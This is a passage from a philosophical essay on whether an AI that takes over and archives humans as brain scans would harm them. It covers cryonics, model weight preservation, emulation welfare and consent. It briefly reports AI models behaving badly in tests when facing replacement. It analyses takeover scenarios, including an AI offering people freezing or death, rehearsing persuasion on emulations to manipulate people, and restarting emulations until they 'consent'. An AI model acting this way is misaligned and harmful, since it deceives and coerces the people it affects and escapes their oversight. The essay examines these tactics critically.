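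McMahan's discount makes the gamble look worse. Suppose the teacher's connection to her next 40 years averages 0.9, while her connection to a thousand-year life averages 0.3. Her interest in the 40 years is 0.9 × 40 = 36, and her interest in a 5% chance of the thousand-year life is 0.05 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 15. The gamble would lose her 21 even with no chance of a terrible revival. These figures are invented too, but most people's connection to the distant future is probably much weaker than their connection to the next few decades.

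The calculation is different for someone with a month to live. She has almost nothing to lose if the scan never runs, so even a 1% chance of a good revival might be worth taking if she didn't fear a bad one. People who arrange to have their brains preserved therefore aren't necessarily foolish to rely on a small chance.

### Suspended animation and cryonics

Doctors already pause people in order to save them. The New Republic's *Cryogenic Preservation Is Changing What It Means to Be Dead* describes emergency doctors in Pittsburgh who were preparing to treat people with knife and gunshot wounds by replacing their blood with icy saltwater. This would cool them to about 10°C and make them appear dead, giving surgeons a better chance of saving them. The pause greatly benefits a man whose surgeon then repairs his heart and warms him up, but a surgeon who cools him and then leaves has let him die,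 even if his body is very well preserved.

Frozen embryos are similar. They show almost no activity, but they aren't dead, because warming them restarts their development. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them viable, meaning they keep the capacity to live. It contrasts them with someone whom a machine chops into cells or atoms, stores and later puts back together. Even if that person came back, she wouldn't have been alive in the meantime. A destructive scan is closer to this machine than to the freezer, and it goes further, because an emulation wouldn't contain any of the scanned person's original cells.

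Cryonics is the practice of storing people at very low temperatures after doctors have declared them dead, in the hope that later technology will revive them. Its supporters often say that a person isn't finally dead while her brain still contains the information that makes her who she is. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle called the loss of that information "information-theoretic death". On his view, a person whose heart has stopped may still be recoverable, but not once her brain has rotted away.

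Merkle's idea explains why a dying person's brain would be worth preserving. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* argues that the case for offering brain preservation to everyone who wants it would become compelling if researchers showed that the procedure preserved even simple memories in higher animals. So far, the paper says, researchers have shown this only in primitive ways in very simple organisms.

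But an AI couldn't use Merkle's idea to show that archiving was harmless. Even if nobody in the archive has finally died, because the AI has kept all of the information, the teacher still loses her 40 years if nobody ever runs the scans. Someone locked in a cell for life is also harmed without dying. Merkle's idea at most changes what we should call the teacher's loss, and it gives the AI a reason not to delete the file.

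The idea that people aren't dead as long as the information needed to reconstruct them survives needs a limit. The heat and light from a cremation carry away some trace of the body, and the laws of physics might allow an unimaginably powerful being to reconstruct the person from them. If information that nobody will ever recover is enough to keep someone from being dead, then perhaps nobody has ever died. So the idea must cover only information that a future technology could actually recover. How much comfort it offers then depends on the chance that someone will have the technology and choose to use it.

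People who sign up for cryonics compare being preserved with being buried or cremated, because they expect the procedure to begin after their natural lives have ended. They also pay an organisation whose purpose is to preserve them until someone can revive them. An AI that archives a healthy teacher takes away the natural life she would otherwise have had, and it might not intend to revive her.

### How people store retired AI models

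Humans may soon have to decide what to do with stored minds they have made. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make people delete digital minds very often and replace them with newer ones that earn more on the same hardware. A mind could be mature and able to live for a very long time, but be deleted after a few days. If dying young is worse for those who could have lived longer, each deletion might deprive the mind of a great deal.

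In a later list of tentative proposals, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing enough information about the most advanced AIs to reconstruct them. Ideally, developers would save the complete state of every running system at every step, but Bostrom and Shulman think this would probably cost far too much. They would prefer developers to save at least each system's final state when switching it off. If even that was too expensive, developers could keep everything needed to recreate the final state exactly, including the original model, the random numbers it used and what its users typed. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that spending about 0.1% of an AI's budget on this may be reasonable.

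They also see storage as a way to separate safety from fairness. People might have to restrict an early AI because it could be dangerous, but if they kept a copy, they could compensate it once the danger had passed. An AI fighting its rivals for control of the Earth could make the same argument for archiving humans. This would be one of the better reasons for an archive, but it works only if the AI eventually revives people, because they can't be compensated while they exist only as stored scans.

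Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) puts part of this idea into practice. In November, the company promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of models it used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. A model's weights are the numbers, learned during training, that determine how it responds. Anthropic's reasons were that some users miss old models, researchers want to study them, some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and, most speculatively, retirement might matter to the models themselves. The company also said it would interview models before retiring them, though it didn't promise to do what they asked.

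Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to the model. Anthropic also gave it a place to publish essays, because the model had asked for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic hasn't promised to do this for every model, since keeping each extra model running adds to its costs. For the others, its *Model deprecations* expresses only the hope of making past models available again "at some point". So most retired models are roughly like an unrun scan whose owner might run it one day.

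A commenter on *Anthropic Commits to Model Weight Preservation* suggests restarting old models occasionally to satisfy their wish to survive. If a model did have interests, this would be better than leaving it in storage forever, just as waking a coma patient for one day a month would be better than never waking him.

An AI that archived people might cite this precedent, arguing that humans stored its predecessors without running them and thought they were being considerate. But the two cases differ in several ways.

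It isn't clear whom the weights preserve. *Model weight preservation*, a 2026 post about Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights, distinguishes the model in general from a copy on a particular computer and from a single conversation, which may move between several computers. If the being that matters morally is the conversation, keeping the weights might do as little for it as keeping a man's DNA would do for him. One objection to this comparison is that weights contain most of a model's psychology, whereas DNA doesn't contain a man's. But the post answers that even if someone in a faraway galaxy had the same psychology and DNA as the man, that person's survival wouldn't be his.

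In this respect a good brain scan would preserve more than weights do. The weights don't change during a conversation, so they don't record what a user told the model an hour ago. The teacher's scan might contain her last lesson, her worry about her son and the tune in her head. It would also be connected to a single life, whereas the same weights may be used in millions of conversations at once.

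Archiving a human is more clearly harmful than retiring a current AI model. Nobody knows whether current models have interests, and Anthropic can keep an exact copy of one by saving the file. To scan the teacher, an AI has to destroy her healthy brain and end a life in which she certainly had interests. If the AI never runs the scan, she has lost 40 years on any version of the deprivation account, whereas Anthropic may deprive nobody of anything by never running an old model again.

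There may also be good reasons to delete some models. Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, worries about a model that turns out to be extremely dangerous, for example because it can design biological weapons. Keeping its weights would be reckless if someone could steal them or the AI could escape with them. A stored human would pose far less danger to a superintelligence, and storing her or waking her up would use only a tiny part of its resources. Anthropic can say that it can't afford to run every old model, but an AI with the resources of many galaxies couldn't give a lack of resources as its reason for not running the teacher.

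## What harms could follow if the scan is run or copied?

If an AI destroys the piano teacher's brain and never runs the scan, she loses 40 years of life, but nobody can frighten or hurt her in storage. If the AI runs the scan, there may be somebody in the computer who can suffer, and the AI can make as many copies of that person as it likes. If it scans her from outside her skull instead, she goes home, but the AI keeps a file that contains her memories.

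### Living alongside one's own scan

An AI that could read the teacher's scan might learn things she had never told anyone, as well as secrets that other people had told her, whereas a thief who stole her diary would learn only what she chose to write down. The AI could find out from her memories that her son had once been in prison, even if he had never let anyone scan him. She also couldn't fix this the way she could fix a stolen password, because she can't change the facts of her past, such as her childhood.

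The AI could also use the scan to predict what the teacher would do, and so to manipulate her. If it wanted her to sign away her house, it could start an emulation of her, try one way of asking, then restart the emulation and try another until it found words that worked. When it used those words on the teacher, she would think she had made up her own mind. Being predictable isn't bad in itself, and her husband probably knows what she will order in a restaurant, but he can't practise persuading her on a copy. The emulation could also ring her son and say it was his mother. He would have no easy way of telling that it wasn't, and it might not be lying, since it would believe it was her.

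A superintelligence might be able to manipulate most people without a scan, so it is hard to say how much power a scan would add. A scan would presumably help most with people who are hard to persuade. The rehearsals could do harm even if the AI never spoke to the teacher, because each one would use an emulation that might be conscious.

Governments already recognise some of these interests. In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on neurotechnology, meaning devices and procedures that interact with the nervous system. It covers data about the structure of the nervous system as well as its activity, so a brain scan would count. It also covers data such as heart rate and eye movements when someone could use them to infer a person's mental state. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* describes further provisions against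 manipulation.

| Interest | What the Recommendation asks of governments | What an AI might do with the teacher's scan |
|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Require explicit opt-in or a legal basis for collecting or sharing neural data, except in life-threatening medical emergencies | Read her memories or sell the file |
| Freedom of thought | Prevent the use of neurotechnology for social control or unlawful surveillance of mental states | Look for signs that she might resist |
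| Freedom from manipulation | Ban the manipulative use of neural data in systems that recommend things to people, and restrict its use for nudging them | Rehearse on an emulation until it finds words that work |
| Control over who holds the data | Stop employers from sharing workers' neural data outside the business without their explicit approval | Give copies to other AIs |

The Recommendation isn't legally binding, according to Inside Privacy, and existing protection is patchy. UN News (2025) reports that companies that make headbands, watches and ear pods for tracking sleep or heart rate are free to sell the data. Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’* reported that four American states had passed laws protecting neural data since 2024. An AI that had seized power could ignore the Recommendation and the laws, but they are still good evidence of what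 people think is at stake. A scan detailed enough to rebuild someone's mind would threaten her mental privacy far more than a headband that picks up brain waves.

An AI might invoke the medical emergency exception to consent, arguing that it didn't need anyone to opt in because everyone was about to die. This would be a bad excuse if the AI had caused the emergency. The exception also presumably exists so that doctors can treat unconscious patients, and it wouldn't entitle them to keep and sell the patients' data.

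### The emulation's own claims

These rules protect the person the data describe. If the AI runs the scan and emulations can be conscious, the emulation needs protection too, because it is a moral patient whether or not it is the teacher. If the AI torments the Lisbon emulation, the victim is either the teacher or somebody who has her memories and feels everything she would feel, so the AI couldn't excuse the torment by proving that the emulation isn't her.

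The AI might not know whether emulations are conscious. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad (2025) argue that this wouldn't excuse treating them badly. They think it would be reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that an emulation of a human brain is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1% chance that its interests are comparable to a human's. Even at 1%, treating it badly would need a justification, because nobody would let an airline impose a risk that large on its passengers. They also compare the emulation to a coma patient who is probably conscious. Doing something that would hurt him if he were conscious is wrong even if he turns out to have felt nothing.

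This seems right, though someone convinced by a biological theory of consciousness might put the chance well below 1%. Bradley and Saad reply that such theories are neither popular nor well supported. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, about 22% of specialists in the philosophy of mind rejected or leaned against consciousness in future AI systems, and about 50% accepted or leaned towards it. The question was about AI in general, and the case for consciousness is stronger for an emulation than for most AI because an emulation copies the workings of a brain.

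### What an AI could do to an emulation

Bradley and Saad tell a story set in 2080, in which a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe and useful, the company tests and retrains her for what she would experience as millions of years. Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs the company plausibly commits: creating Emma for its own purposes, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, monitoring her thoughts, exploiting her work, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political say.

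Emma's mind is a blend of many people's, and at first she is too confused to have beliefs. An emulation of the piano teacher would start with the teacher's own memories and attachments, so some of what is done to Emma would be worse if done to the emulation. OpenMind puts Emma through bereavement to check that grief doesn't make her dangerous. An AI studying grief could tell the teacher's emulation that her son had died, record her reaction, then restart her from the saved file and tell her again in different words. It could repeat this many times, and she would never remember having heard the news before.

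OpenMind also deceives Emma constantly. It lets her think she has escaped, to see what she will do. It finds that she is most productive at office work when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. An AI could deceive an emulation even more thoroughly, because the computer would produce everything she saw and heard. The Lisbon emulation might not know that Lisbon was simulated, or that the husband she had breakfast with was a program that felt nothing.

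Editing seems to me the most disturbing of these harms, because it can hide the others. When Emma begins to think that humans shouldn't dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief and makes her new values feel like her own. If an AI did this to the teacher's emulation, she might sincerely report that she was happy and had never wanted to leave, and nobody could learn much from her report. A large enough edit might also replace her with someone else. If the AI removed her love of music and her memories of her son, anyone who thinks identity depends on psychology would have to ask whether the teacher was still there.

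Bradley and Saad say that confining an innocent person is wrong however much freedom she has inside the prison, so keeping an emulation in a simulation she couldn't leave would be wrong even if it were large and beautiful. She would depend on her keeper even more than a prisoner does. A prisoner can go on hunger strike, but if an emulation refused to cooperate, an AI could restart her from a backup made before she thought of refusing. Backups might also prevent her from escaping by dying.

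Deletion might deprive an emulation of an indefinitely long life. Bradley and Saad consider saving backups to avoid this, but they doubt that anyone could say when to make them or guarantee that nobody would eventually destroy them. The company's most promising defence is that Emma's life is so bad that deleting her is a mercy, but Bradley and Saad point out that the company can't then also claim to have treated her well.

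OpenMind might say that it makes up for all this with pleasure. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from Schwitzgebel, who can't justify punching a colleague in the nose by pointing out that he once supported a large pay rise for her. OpenMind might instead make Emma want whatever it does to her. In a case from Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, engineers build a conscious spacecraft, Sun Probe, that longs to plunge into the sun and send back its findings. People disagree about whether building it would be wrong. But Sun Probe has these desires from the beginning, whereas the AI would have to change what the teacher's emulation wanted before she welcomed the treatment, and that change would itself need a justification.

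Bradley and Saad warn that emulations might also suffer in ways that humans can't imagine, since their minds could become very different from ours. This is a reason for caution, but it is hard to say how much, because nobody can estimate the chance of a harm they can't describe.

### Why would an AI mistreat emulations?

OpenMind mistreats Emma because it fears her and wants to sell her work. A superintelligence would need other reasons to mistreat her, since it would have little to fear from a piano teacher and could build better workers.

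In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) describe how an AI might run conscious simulations of people to study human psychology, put them in whatever situations it was studying, and destroy them afterwards. Following Bostrom, they call this "mind crime", and an AI could commit it out of indifference rather than cruelty. They also suggest that an AI might create suffering minds, or threaten to, in order to blackmail another agent that cares about suffering.

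The possibility of blackmail makes selling scans to aliens look more dangerous, because an AI could threaten the same aliens who would buy scans out of concern for humans. If they would pay for the teacher to have a good life, they might pay more to prevent a terrible one. If they were known never to give in to threats, the AI would have less reason to threaten them, but the teacher couldn't know this when the AI scanned her.

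A different danger comes from an AI that nearly shares human values. Sotala and Gloor point out that some Victorians opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from human history might give far too much weight to a similar idea. For example, it might believe that hardship gives human lives meaning, and make sure that every emulation had plenty of it. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have no reason to do this. Soares predicts that an AI with slight concern for humans would build its own improved version of them. The result might be worse than extinction, as well as a poor substitute for survival.

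Sotala and Gloor argue that suffering on an astronomical scale is about as probable as human extinction, but they support this mainly by describing how it could happen, without estimating how likely each route is. Their argument is reason enough to pay attention to the danger, but the teacher can't use it to judge whether being run is more likely to be good or bad for her.

### A thousand copies

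Copying makes all of this matter much more. If an AI scans the teacher once and runs a thousand copies for a year each, they have a thousand years of experience between them, 25 times the 40 years she would have had. If the copies run a hundred times faster than a brain, they have 100,000 years of experience in that same calendar year. In Bradley and Saad's story, one stage of Emma's training takes just under two calendar years and about ten million subjective ones. The numbers are fictional, but they show how quickly a company could create more suffering than any human could experience in a lifetime.

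If a thousand copies had exactly the same experience for a year, I doubt that this would count as only one year of experience, because switching off one copy wouldn't stop the others from feeling pain. Most uses of the scan also wouldn't produce identical experiences. An AI studying grief would learn nothing by running the same conversation a thousand times, so it would vary the conditions, and the copies would soon have different lives.

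Copying can also turn a small risk into a near certainty. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of ending up in terrible conditions. The chance that at least one of a thousand does is

1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.99996,

and on average ten of them will. The risks might not be independent, though. If a single AI controls all the copies, perhaps there is a 99% chance that it treats every one of them well and a 1% chance that it treats every one of them terribly. The average is still ten, but the likeliest result is that nobody suffers, and the worst result is a thousand terrible lives.

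Bradley and Saad think that benefits in some lives can't make up for wrongs in others. If a man steals from one woman and gives a generous present to another, the first still has a complaint. Someone who adds up well-being might be satisfied if 990 copies lived well and ten lived terribly, but having memories in common with the 990 wouldn't give the ten any share in their happiness.

It is less clear how bad it is to delete one copy while others continue. OpenMind lets Emma split a problem among short-lived copies, which each solve a part and report back. If a copy of the teacher has been running for ten minutes, nearly everything in her mind also exists in the other copies, and on Parfit's view deleting her might be little worse than making her forget those ten minutes. But after a year in Oslo, she would have friends and plans that no other copy had. An AI could keep every copy's life short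 so that it never had much to lose, but this seems a bad way to respect someone, because the copy could still want to keep living.

Copies are also hard to recall. If the AI sells the teacher's file and the buyer resells it, deleting the first copy leaves the others in circulation. An archive might last millions of years, and a single untrustworthy person or machine that gets hold of it in that time could misuse it. This is a reason to delete a scan that nobody intends to revive, but the chance that somebody will later want to revive it is a reason to keep it.

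### Emulations that live well

A thousand copies could equally have a thousand good years. The teacher's emulation might live in a house by the sea with emulations of her husband and son, with no arthritis or risk of cancer. She could spend a decade learning the cello, visit cities that no longer exist, and keep backups in case of an accident. She might choose to know that it was all simulated and not mind very much, since she would still be making real music and her friends would still be people.

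Sotala and Gloor report some reasons for optimism. Bostrom once argued that a civilisation able to settle space would probably also be able to give its members lives worth living. Many people want the future to go well, and hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. Ben West suggests that people who do cruel things are mostly lazy rather than evil, so cruelty tends to disappear when there is an easier way to get the same result. If meat grown from cells became cheaper than meat from factory farms, the farms might close. Likewise, an AI might stop running conscious emulations to learn about grief if it could learn the same things without them using fewer resources.

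The economist Robin Hanson expects emulations in a competitive economy to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that he assumes happiness and productivity go together. Bostrom worries that anxious or unhappy minds might work better. These arguments have little bearing on human emulations in a world run by a superintelligence, because their work would be worth so little. They would be supported by the AI rather than employed, so their lives would depend on what it wanted for them.

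If a superintelligence wanted emulations to live well, it could probably manage this more easily than OpenMind could. Much of Emma's mistreatment comes from the company's need to make sure she isn't a threat. A superintelligence wouldn't have to deceive the teacher's emulation to find out whether she was dangerous, or protect itself by stunting her abilities. It could tell her the truth, leave her mind alone and let her decide where to live and whom to see.

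A person run from a scan would still need some safeguards. She should be able to stop, and the AI shouldn't restart her from a backup if she does. She should also have a say in whether it copies her, because a copy might be the one who suffers for a bad decision. But she couldn't enforce any of this. A good life that depends on the AI staying kind is still good, but most people would want more security, especially if that life might last a million years.

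### Can anyone wrong the dead through their data?

If the AI has only a record of the teacher, or a scan that it never runs, there is no emulation to mistreat. One could still object to some things the AI might do, such as publishing her diary or making a puppet with her voice that told jokes about her son.

People are already making very crude copies of the dead. *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry* (Öhman and Floridi, 2018) describes companies that turn a dead person's messages into a chatbot so that relatives can "stay in touch". Öhman and Floridi worry that a company will produce whichever version of the person sells best. They propose treating someone's digital remains as an "informational corpse", part of who the person was and not merely property, and following the rules that museums apply to human remains.

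The International Council of Museums requires its members to treat human remains with dignity. Öhman and Floridi like this rule because it covers groups as well as individuals, and applies whether or not the person is aware of anything. It has helped indigenous peoples recover their ancestors' remains from museums. If it applied to data, nobody could use the data a dead person leaves behind solely as a means to an end such as profit. At a minimum, Öhman and Floridi want companies to tell users how their data may appear after they die, to keep a bot made from that data from becoming radically different from the one the user signed up for, and to stop people from making bots of their dead friends and relatives.

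This would rule out the puppet but not an archive, because museums may keep human remains and even display them if they do so respectfully. An AI that had killed everyone and then looked after their scans with great care might meet this standard very well. The museum rules cover how it should treat the remains it already has, so we need other reasons to object to how it got them.

The main objection to the proposal is that the dead have no interests, as Epicurus would say, and therefore have no moral status on DeGrazia's view. Destroying an old painting might be a terrible waste, but it doesn't wrong the painting. An unconscious patient has dignity because the patient still exists, but if the teacher is gone, it is hard to say whose dignity the puppet offends.

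One could answer that respect for the dead is really for the living. The son would be hurt by the puppet, and people can plan more confidently if they know that others will respect their wishes after they die. This explains a lot of what museums and courts do. But if the AI has archived everyone, nobody is left to be hurt or reassured, so this answer gives the AI no reason to respect the files.

A better answer is that the AI wrongs the teacher as she was when she was alive. Pitcher uses this idea to explain how death can harm someone, and it works at least as well here. Suppose she asked her sister to burn her letters, and the sister sold them to a newspaper instead. If the teacher was living abroad and never found out, most of us would say that her sister had wronged her. It would be odd if the sale stopped being a wrong because she had died the week before. In both cases she had an interest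 in keeping the letters private, and the sale never affected her experience. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter can deny that she was wronged after her death, but must also deny that she was wronged while living abroad, which is hard to accept.

Healey's account of wronging supports the same conclusion even if the dead cannot be harmed, because people could reasonably reject a rule that let anyone do as they liked with the contents of a dead person's mind.

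This gives the dead fairly modest protection. The protection depends on what they cared about, and many people wouldn't mind a historian reading their letters in a thousand years. Making a tasteless puppet of a dead woman also seems much less serious than tormenting a conscious emulation of her, so an AI that had to choose between the two should make the puppet.

An unrun scan deserves more care than a record because someone might run it later. If the AI edits the teacher's memories while the file is in storage, nobody feels anything at the time. But if someone runs the file a century later, the emulation will wake up not knowing her son's name. Whether or not she is the same person as the teacher, she will be worse off because of what the AI did before she existed, much as a child can be harmed by damage to a frozen embryo. If only some of the archived people are running, they seem much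 better placed than the AI to decide what happens to the rest, since some of the files may be their husbands, mothers and friends.

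## Would consent make archiving permissible, and could an AI decide for us?

Many objections to archiving people would be much weaker if those people had agreed to it. A stranger who naps in a man's bed without asking wrongs him, but wouldn't if the man had given him permission. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty calls consent valid when it releases someone from a duty. If the piano teacher gave valid consent to a destructive scan, the AI would no longer have a duty to her to leave her brain alone. She might still lose 40 good years of life, so the scan could harm her without wronging her.

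### What would she have to understand?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient gives informed consent only if she is capable of making the decision, has enough information and chooses voluntarily. Doctors need her consent even when the treatment would help her, and even if she agreed several times and then changed her mind.

Dougherty describes a physician who removes a patient's prostate without telling him that this will make him sterile. The physician wrongs the patient, who signed the form but was unwilling to become sterile. An AI would likewise have to tell the teacher that the scan would destroy her brain, how likely anyone was to run the file, and who else might get a copy. It might not be able to tell her whether she would survive, since people who agree on all the physical facts still disagree about that. But it could tell her that her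 body would die and that a program with her memories might later run, and let her decide whether to call this survival.

Telling her might not be enough. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, report that people who take part in medical research often understand its risks poorly, which on the standard view makes their consent invalid. Applied strictly, this view might rule out any consent to scanning, because nobody knows what it would be like to wake up as an emulation. The encyclopedia also describes a more lenient view, that someone can consent to an experience she doesn't understand if she knows she doesn't understand it and still wants to go ahead. This seems right, because a woman who has never had a child can decide to become a mother even though she can't fully know what motherhood will be like.

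The encyclopedia suggests that consent has to meet a higher standard when a procedure is riskier, more private or more important to someone's life, and when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and no supervisor. An AI that wanted the teacher's data and had no supervisor would therefore have to meet an especially high standard.

It is also hard to see how the teacher could withdraw. Research participants can normally leave a study whenever they like, and the encyclopedia suggests that they can't sign away that right, just as nobody can sell himself into slavery. Once in storage, she couldn't ask to leave or enforce any conditions she had set in advance.

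Her consent might not cover the emulation either. If the emulation is the teacher, she has risked her own future, but if it is somebody else, she has accepted a risk on that person's behalf. Parents do this whenever they have a child, but a mother can't waive her daughter's right to leave home. At most, the teacher could permit the AI to scan her and start the emulation, which would then have to decide for itself.

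### Frozen or killed

Greenblatt imagines one way an AI that cared very slightly about humans might treat them. After a conflict that killed hundreds of millions of people, it might quickly round up most of the survivors and offer each a choice between freezing and death.

Suppose the teacher is in the queue and chooses freezing. She understands the procedure, means what she says, and would be horrified if the AI ignored her answer. Her agreement is real, but it doesn't give the AI permission. Dougherty describes a similar case in which an officer tells an innocent protester that he will go to prison unless he takes part in a research study. Dougherty argues that people have duties to put others in a good enough position to choose, and that someone who breaches such a duty can't justify his actions by pointing to the resulting choice. The AI breached its duty not to threaten the teacher's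 life, and she chose freezing only because of that threat.

Her answer still matters. Suppose a robber lets a woman choose between handing over her watch and her ring, and she gives him the watch because the ring was her mother's. She hasn't given the watch freely, but he would treat her even worse by taking the ring. Similarly, the AI would do something worse by freezing people who would rather die than by freezing people who chose it, although it has no right to freeze either group.

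Consent can be valid even when there is no good alternative. A sick woman can consent to an unpleasant drug even if she will die without it. The encyclopedia also discusses American military doctors who amputated people's legs, with their consent, to save their lives after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. It argues that this was permissible even if American meddling in Haitian politics was partly to blame for the unsafe buildings that injured the patients. Similarly, an AI that had caused a disaster it could no longer stop might get valid consent to scan people, though it would still be responsible for the disaster.

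| Situation | What happens if the teacher refuses | Could her agreement permit the scan? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI threatens to kill her | The AI kills her | No |
| The AI caused a disaster that it can no longer stop | The disaster kills her | Probably, but it wouldn't excuse the disaster |
| A plague that the AI didn't cause and can't cure is killing her | The plague kills her | Yes, if she is well informed |
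| The AI shelters her whatever she decides | She lives in the shelter | Yes, if she is well informed and the AI hasn't manipulated her |

The encyclopedia's point about poor patients supports the last row. If they can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial, their decision to join may not seem very voluntary. It would be more voluntary if the researchers gave them the drug whether or not they joined. An AI could likewise shelter everyone first and ask about scans afterwards. On Greenblatt's estimates, this would require few extra resources, so an AI would have little excuse for making safety conditional on a scan.

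Even in the shelter, the AI could invalidate the teacher's consent by manipulating her. Dougherty describes a physician who gives an anxious patient a sedative that makes people worry less about risks, then gets him to agree to an operation. An AI that chose its words by practising on an emulation of the teacher would be doing something similar, even if everything it said was true.

### Acceptance on reflection

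An AI that didn't have people's consent might appeal to what they would accept after thinking it over. Greenblatt uses this test to decide which uploads to count as deaths, but he doesn't claim that passing it makes an upload permissible. To use the test as a substitute for consent, the AI could predict what the teacher would say if she knew all the facts and had years to consider them. Or it could scan her, run the emulation and ask it afterwards.

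Doctors already rely on such predictions. If an unconscious patient needs emergency surgery and nobody knows her wishes, they presume that she would agree if she could. But they guess because she can't answer, whereas the teacher can say no. A man whose neighbour is away might borrow her ladder because he is sure she wouldn't mind. If she has told him not to, he can't justify taking it by saying that he could have persuaded her in an hour.

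If an AI asked people for consent only after archiving them, their approval wouldn't show that archiving them had been permissible. According to the encyclopedia, algorithms might one day reliably predict that a patient who refuses a treatment would later be glad to have had it. Even if the prediction were correct, forcing the treatment on her could still be wrong. A woman whose parents forced her to marry may come to love her husband, but her parents still wronged her. The AI would also have to run an emulation to find out whether the archived person objected to being run, so a refusal would come too late.

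The AI would also control whom it asked. If 60 out of 100 people would approve of their new lives and the AI revived only those 60, everyone it asked would approve. The other 40 would stay in storage, and no one would hear their objections.

The AI would presumably also judge the results, and it would have an interest in the answer. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt says that if an AI rewired people's brains so that they approved of what it had done, he would count this as death. That rules out the crudest form of cheating, but an AI could influence the teacher's emulation without editing her mind. It could choose which arguments she heard first, whom she met, and how pleasant her life was while she decided.

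It could also restart her from a saved file whenever she reached the wrong conclusion. Suppose she has only a 5% chance of accepting each time she thinks it through, and each attempt is independent. The chance that she accepts at least once in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.994.

The AI could therefore almost always get a sincere acceptance from someone who would nearly always refuse.

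Her reflection would mean much only if someone other than the AI set the conditions beforehand, let her go through it only once, and made sure she heard from people who disagreed with the AI. It is hard to see who could do this after a takeover. Her acceptance might still be some evidence that things had turned out well for her, but it wouldn't be permission.

### The case for acting without consent

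One could argue that an AI shouldn't always need permission. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive now will presumably die. A scan might save some of them, and an AI might know far better than they do whether it would.

Suppose a retired bus driver has an hour to live. He refuses a scan because he has heard that emulations are always in pain. The AI knows that this is false and that it could give him centuries of good life, but it can't convince him in time. This is about the strongest case for ignoring a refusal, and it applies only to people who are about to die. The piano teacher has 40 good years left, so the AI could wait and ask her again.

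The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an act paternalistic when the person affected would prefer not to be treated that way and the only justification is that it makes them better off. A husband who hides sleeping pills from his depressed wife may be acting paternalistically. An AI that scanned the bus driver to sell the file would not be, and it couldn't defend the scan as being for the driver's own good.

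In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) gives the basic argument for paternalism, which is that if we can stop people from harming themselves, we have no reason not to. He also describes two standard objections: that allowing paternalism tends to do more harm than good in the long run, and that it violates a right to autonomy whatever its results.

A large gap in knowledge weakens the objection about harm. People often know what is good for them better than doctors or officials do, partly because they know what they care about. An AI that could read the bus driver's brain might know even that better than he does. Dworkin argues in *Paternalism* that Mill's utilitarian objection establishes only a presumption against interfering with people's choices. Enough knowledge might overcome that presumption. But the driver can't check whether the AI is right, or whether it wants his scan for something else.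 A rule that let AIs override people whenever the AIs were confident would also help AIs that were mistaken or lying.

The objection about autonomy depends much less on who knows more. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds even if every doctor in the hospital knows it would save her life. Dworkin thinks even an appeal to the value of free choice leaves room for some paternalism. An AI might say it was protecting the driver's freedom, since the dead can't choose anything, but the same argument would equally justify forcing the transfusion on the Witness.

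Unlike the Witness, the driver has made a factual mistake. According to Arneson, "soft" paternalists would allow interference only when a choice isn't substantially voluntary. In Mill's example, it is fine to grab a man who is about to step onto a rotten bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The encyclopedia's article on informed consent describes a patient who refuses an operation that would prevent a moderate disability because he has misunderstood the facts. There is no time to correct him. Present medical practice forbids strapping him to the bed, though some philosophers would allow forced treatment in somewhat similar cases.

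The AI should probably respect the driver's refusal to be scanned, though one could reasonably think otherwise because his whole future is at stake. The man on the bridge can still cross once he knows the danger, but the scan would put the driver at the mercy of whoever held the file, perhaps for millions of years.

### Are we like children to it?

Knowing more than someone isn't enough to justify deciding for them. A cancer specialist knows far more about cancer than her patient, but she still has to accept his refusal of treatment. A father can decide to take his six-year-old son to the dentist partly because he knows more, but also because the boy can't yet weigh a sore mouth today against healthy teeth in ten years. Adults can still make that kind of judgment when an AI is more intelligent than they are, so an AI deciding for us would be unlike a father deciding for his son.

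Parents' authority also ends when their children grow up, and other adults can step in if the parents abuse it, whereas an AI's authority over humans might never end and nobody might be able to intervene. An AI that knew so much more than people should usually be good at explaining things to them. It would have a better case for treating adults like children if some of what it knew was impossible to explain.

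### Conitzer's ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow got humans to serve them. He uses this scenario to ask whether people could sensibly instruct a superintelligence, but his examples also raise a problem for consent.

In one version, humans may only give the ants information. They can say where to find food but can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a fungus strikes. In another, humans may act, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

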